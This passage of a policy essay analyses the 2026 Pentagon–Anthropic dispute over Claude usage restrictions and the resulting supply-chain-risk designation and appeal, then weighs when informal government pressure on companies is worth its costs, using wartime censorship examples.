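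The government argues that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes Anthropic prohibited. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. But commanders could still worry about who would interpret a phrase like "mass surveillance" during an operation, and whether the supplier might change the model if it disagreed with them.

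On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's petition as saying the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In its earlier brief, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive one of the determinations dated March 3 until March 19.

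The government was entitled to stop buying Claude, and its worry about depending on a supplier with other priorities was reasonable. But that worry applies to some degree to any company that can change its own models, and it doesn't explain well why Anthropic's openly stated disagreement over contract terms led to a ban on contractors' unrelated business. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of ordinary procurement channels. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

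Other companies will probably adjust their behavior before the courts finish. A developer that wants to prohibit some use of its models now has to consider that it could lose other customers as well as the Pentagon's business. In June the government also punished Anthropic for too little restraint, with the export control letter over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had different reasons each time, but a company could reasonably infer that restraint is safe only when officials want it. In the terms of the threat model, restraint no longer reliably reduces the risk of punishment, so a company has less reason to accept a burden in advance.

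### When informal pressure is worth its costs

Officials can make a request the same day they learn of a danger, while a law may take years. The request about the balloon bombs could not have waited for a law. A quiet request can also protect a secret that a public proceeding would expose. The Navy refused to testify in the Midway case for fear of exposing one. Officials can also easily change a request that turns out badly, as Price's office did when it revised its weather rule soon after the tornadoes of March 1942.

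Officials are likely to make too many requests because the burden falls almost entirely on the company and the public, and the public can't object if a request stays secret. Price knew about this problem when he complained of "volunteer firemen". Secrecy also makes errors harder to notice, and the people who could point them out may depend on the official for a licence or a contract. Companies that officials know well can argue with them in private, while a small competitor may not even learn the terms of the request.

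The case for informal pressure is strongest in the first days or weeks of an emergency, and for secrets that will soon lose their value. It weakens as the restraint continues, because officials have time to explain the rules, set up an appeals process and ask the legislature for authority. By August 2026 the White House had spent two months on its AI framework, so the need for speed could no longer explain why the framework stayed secret.
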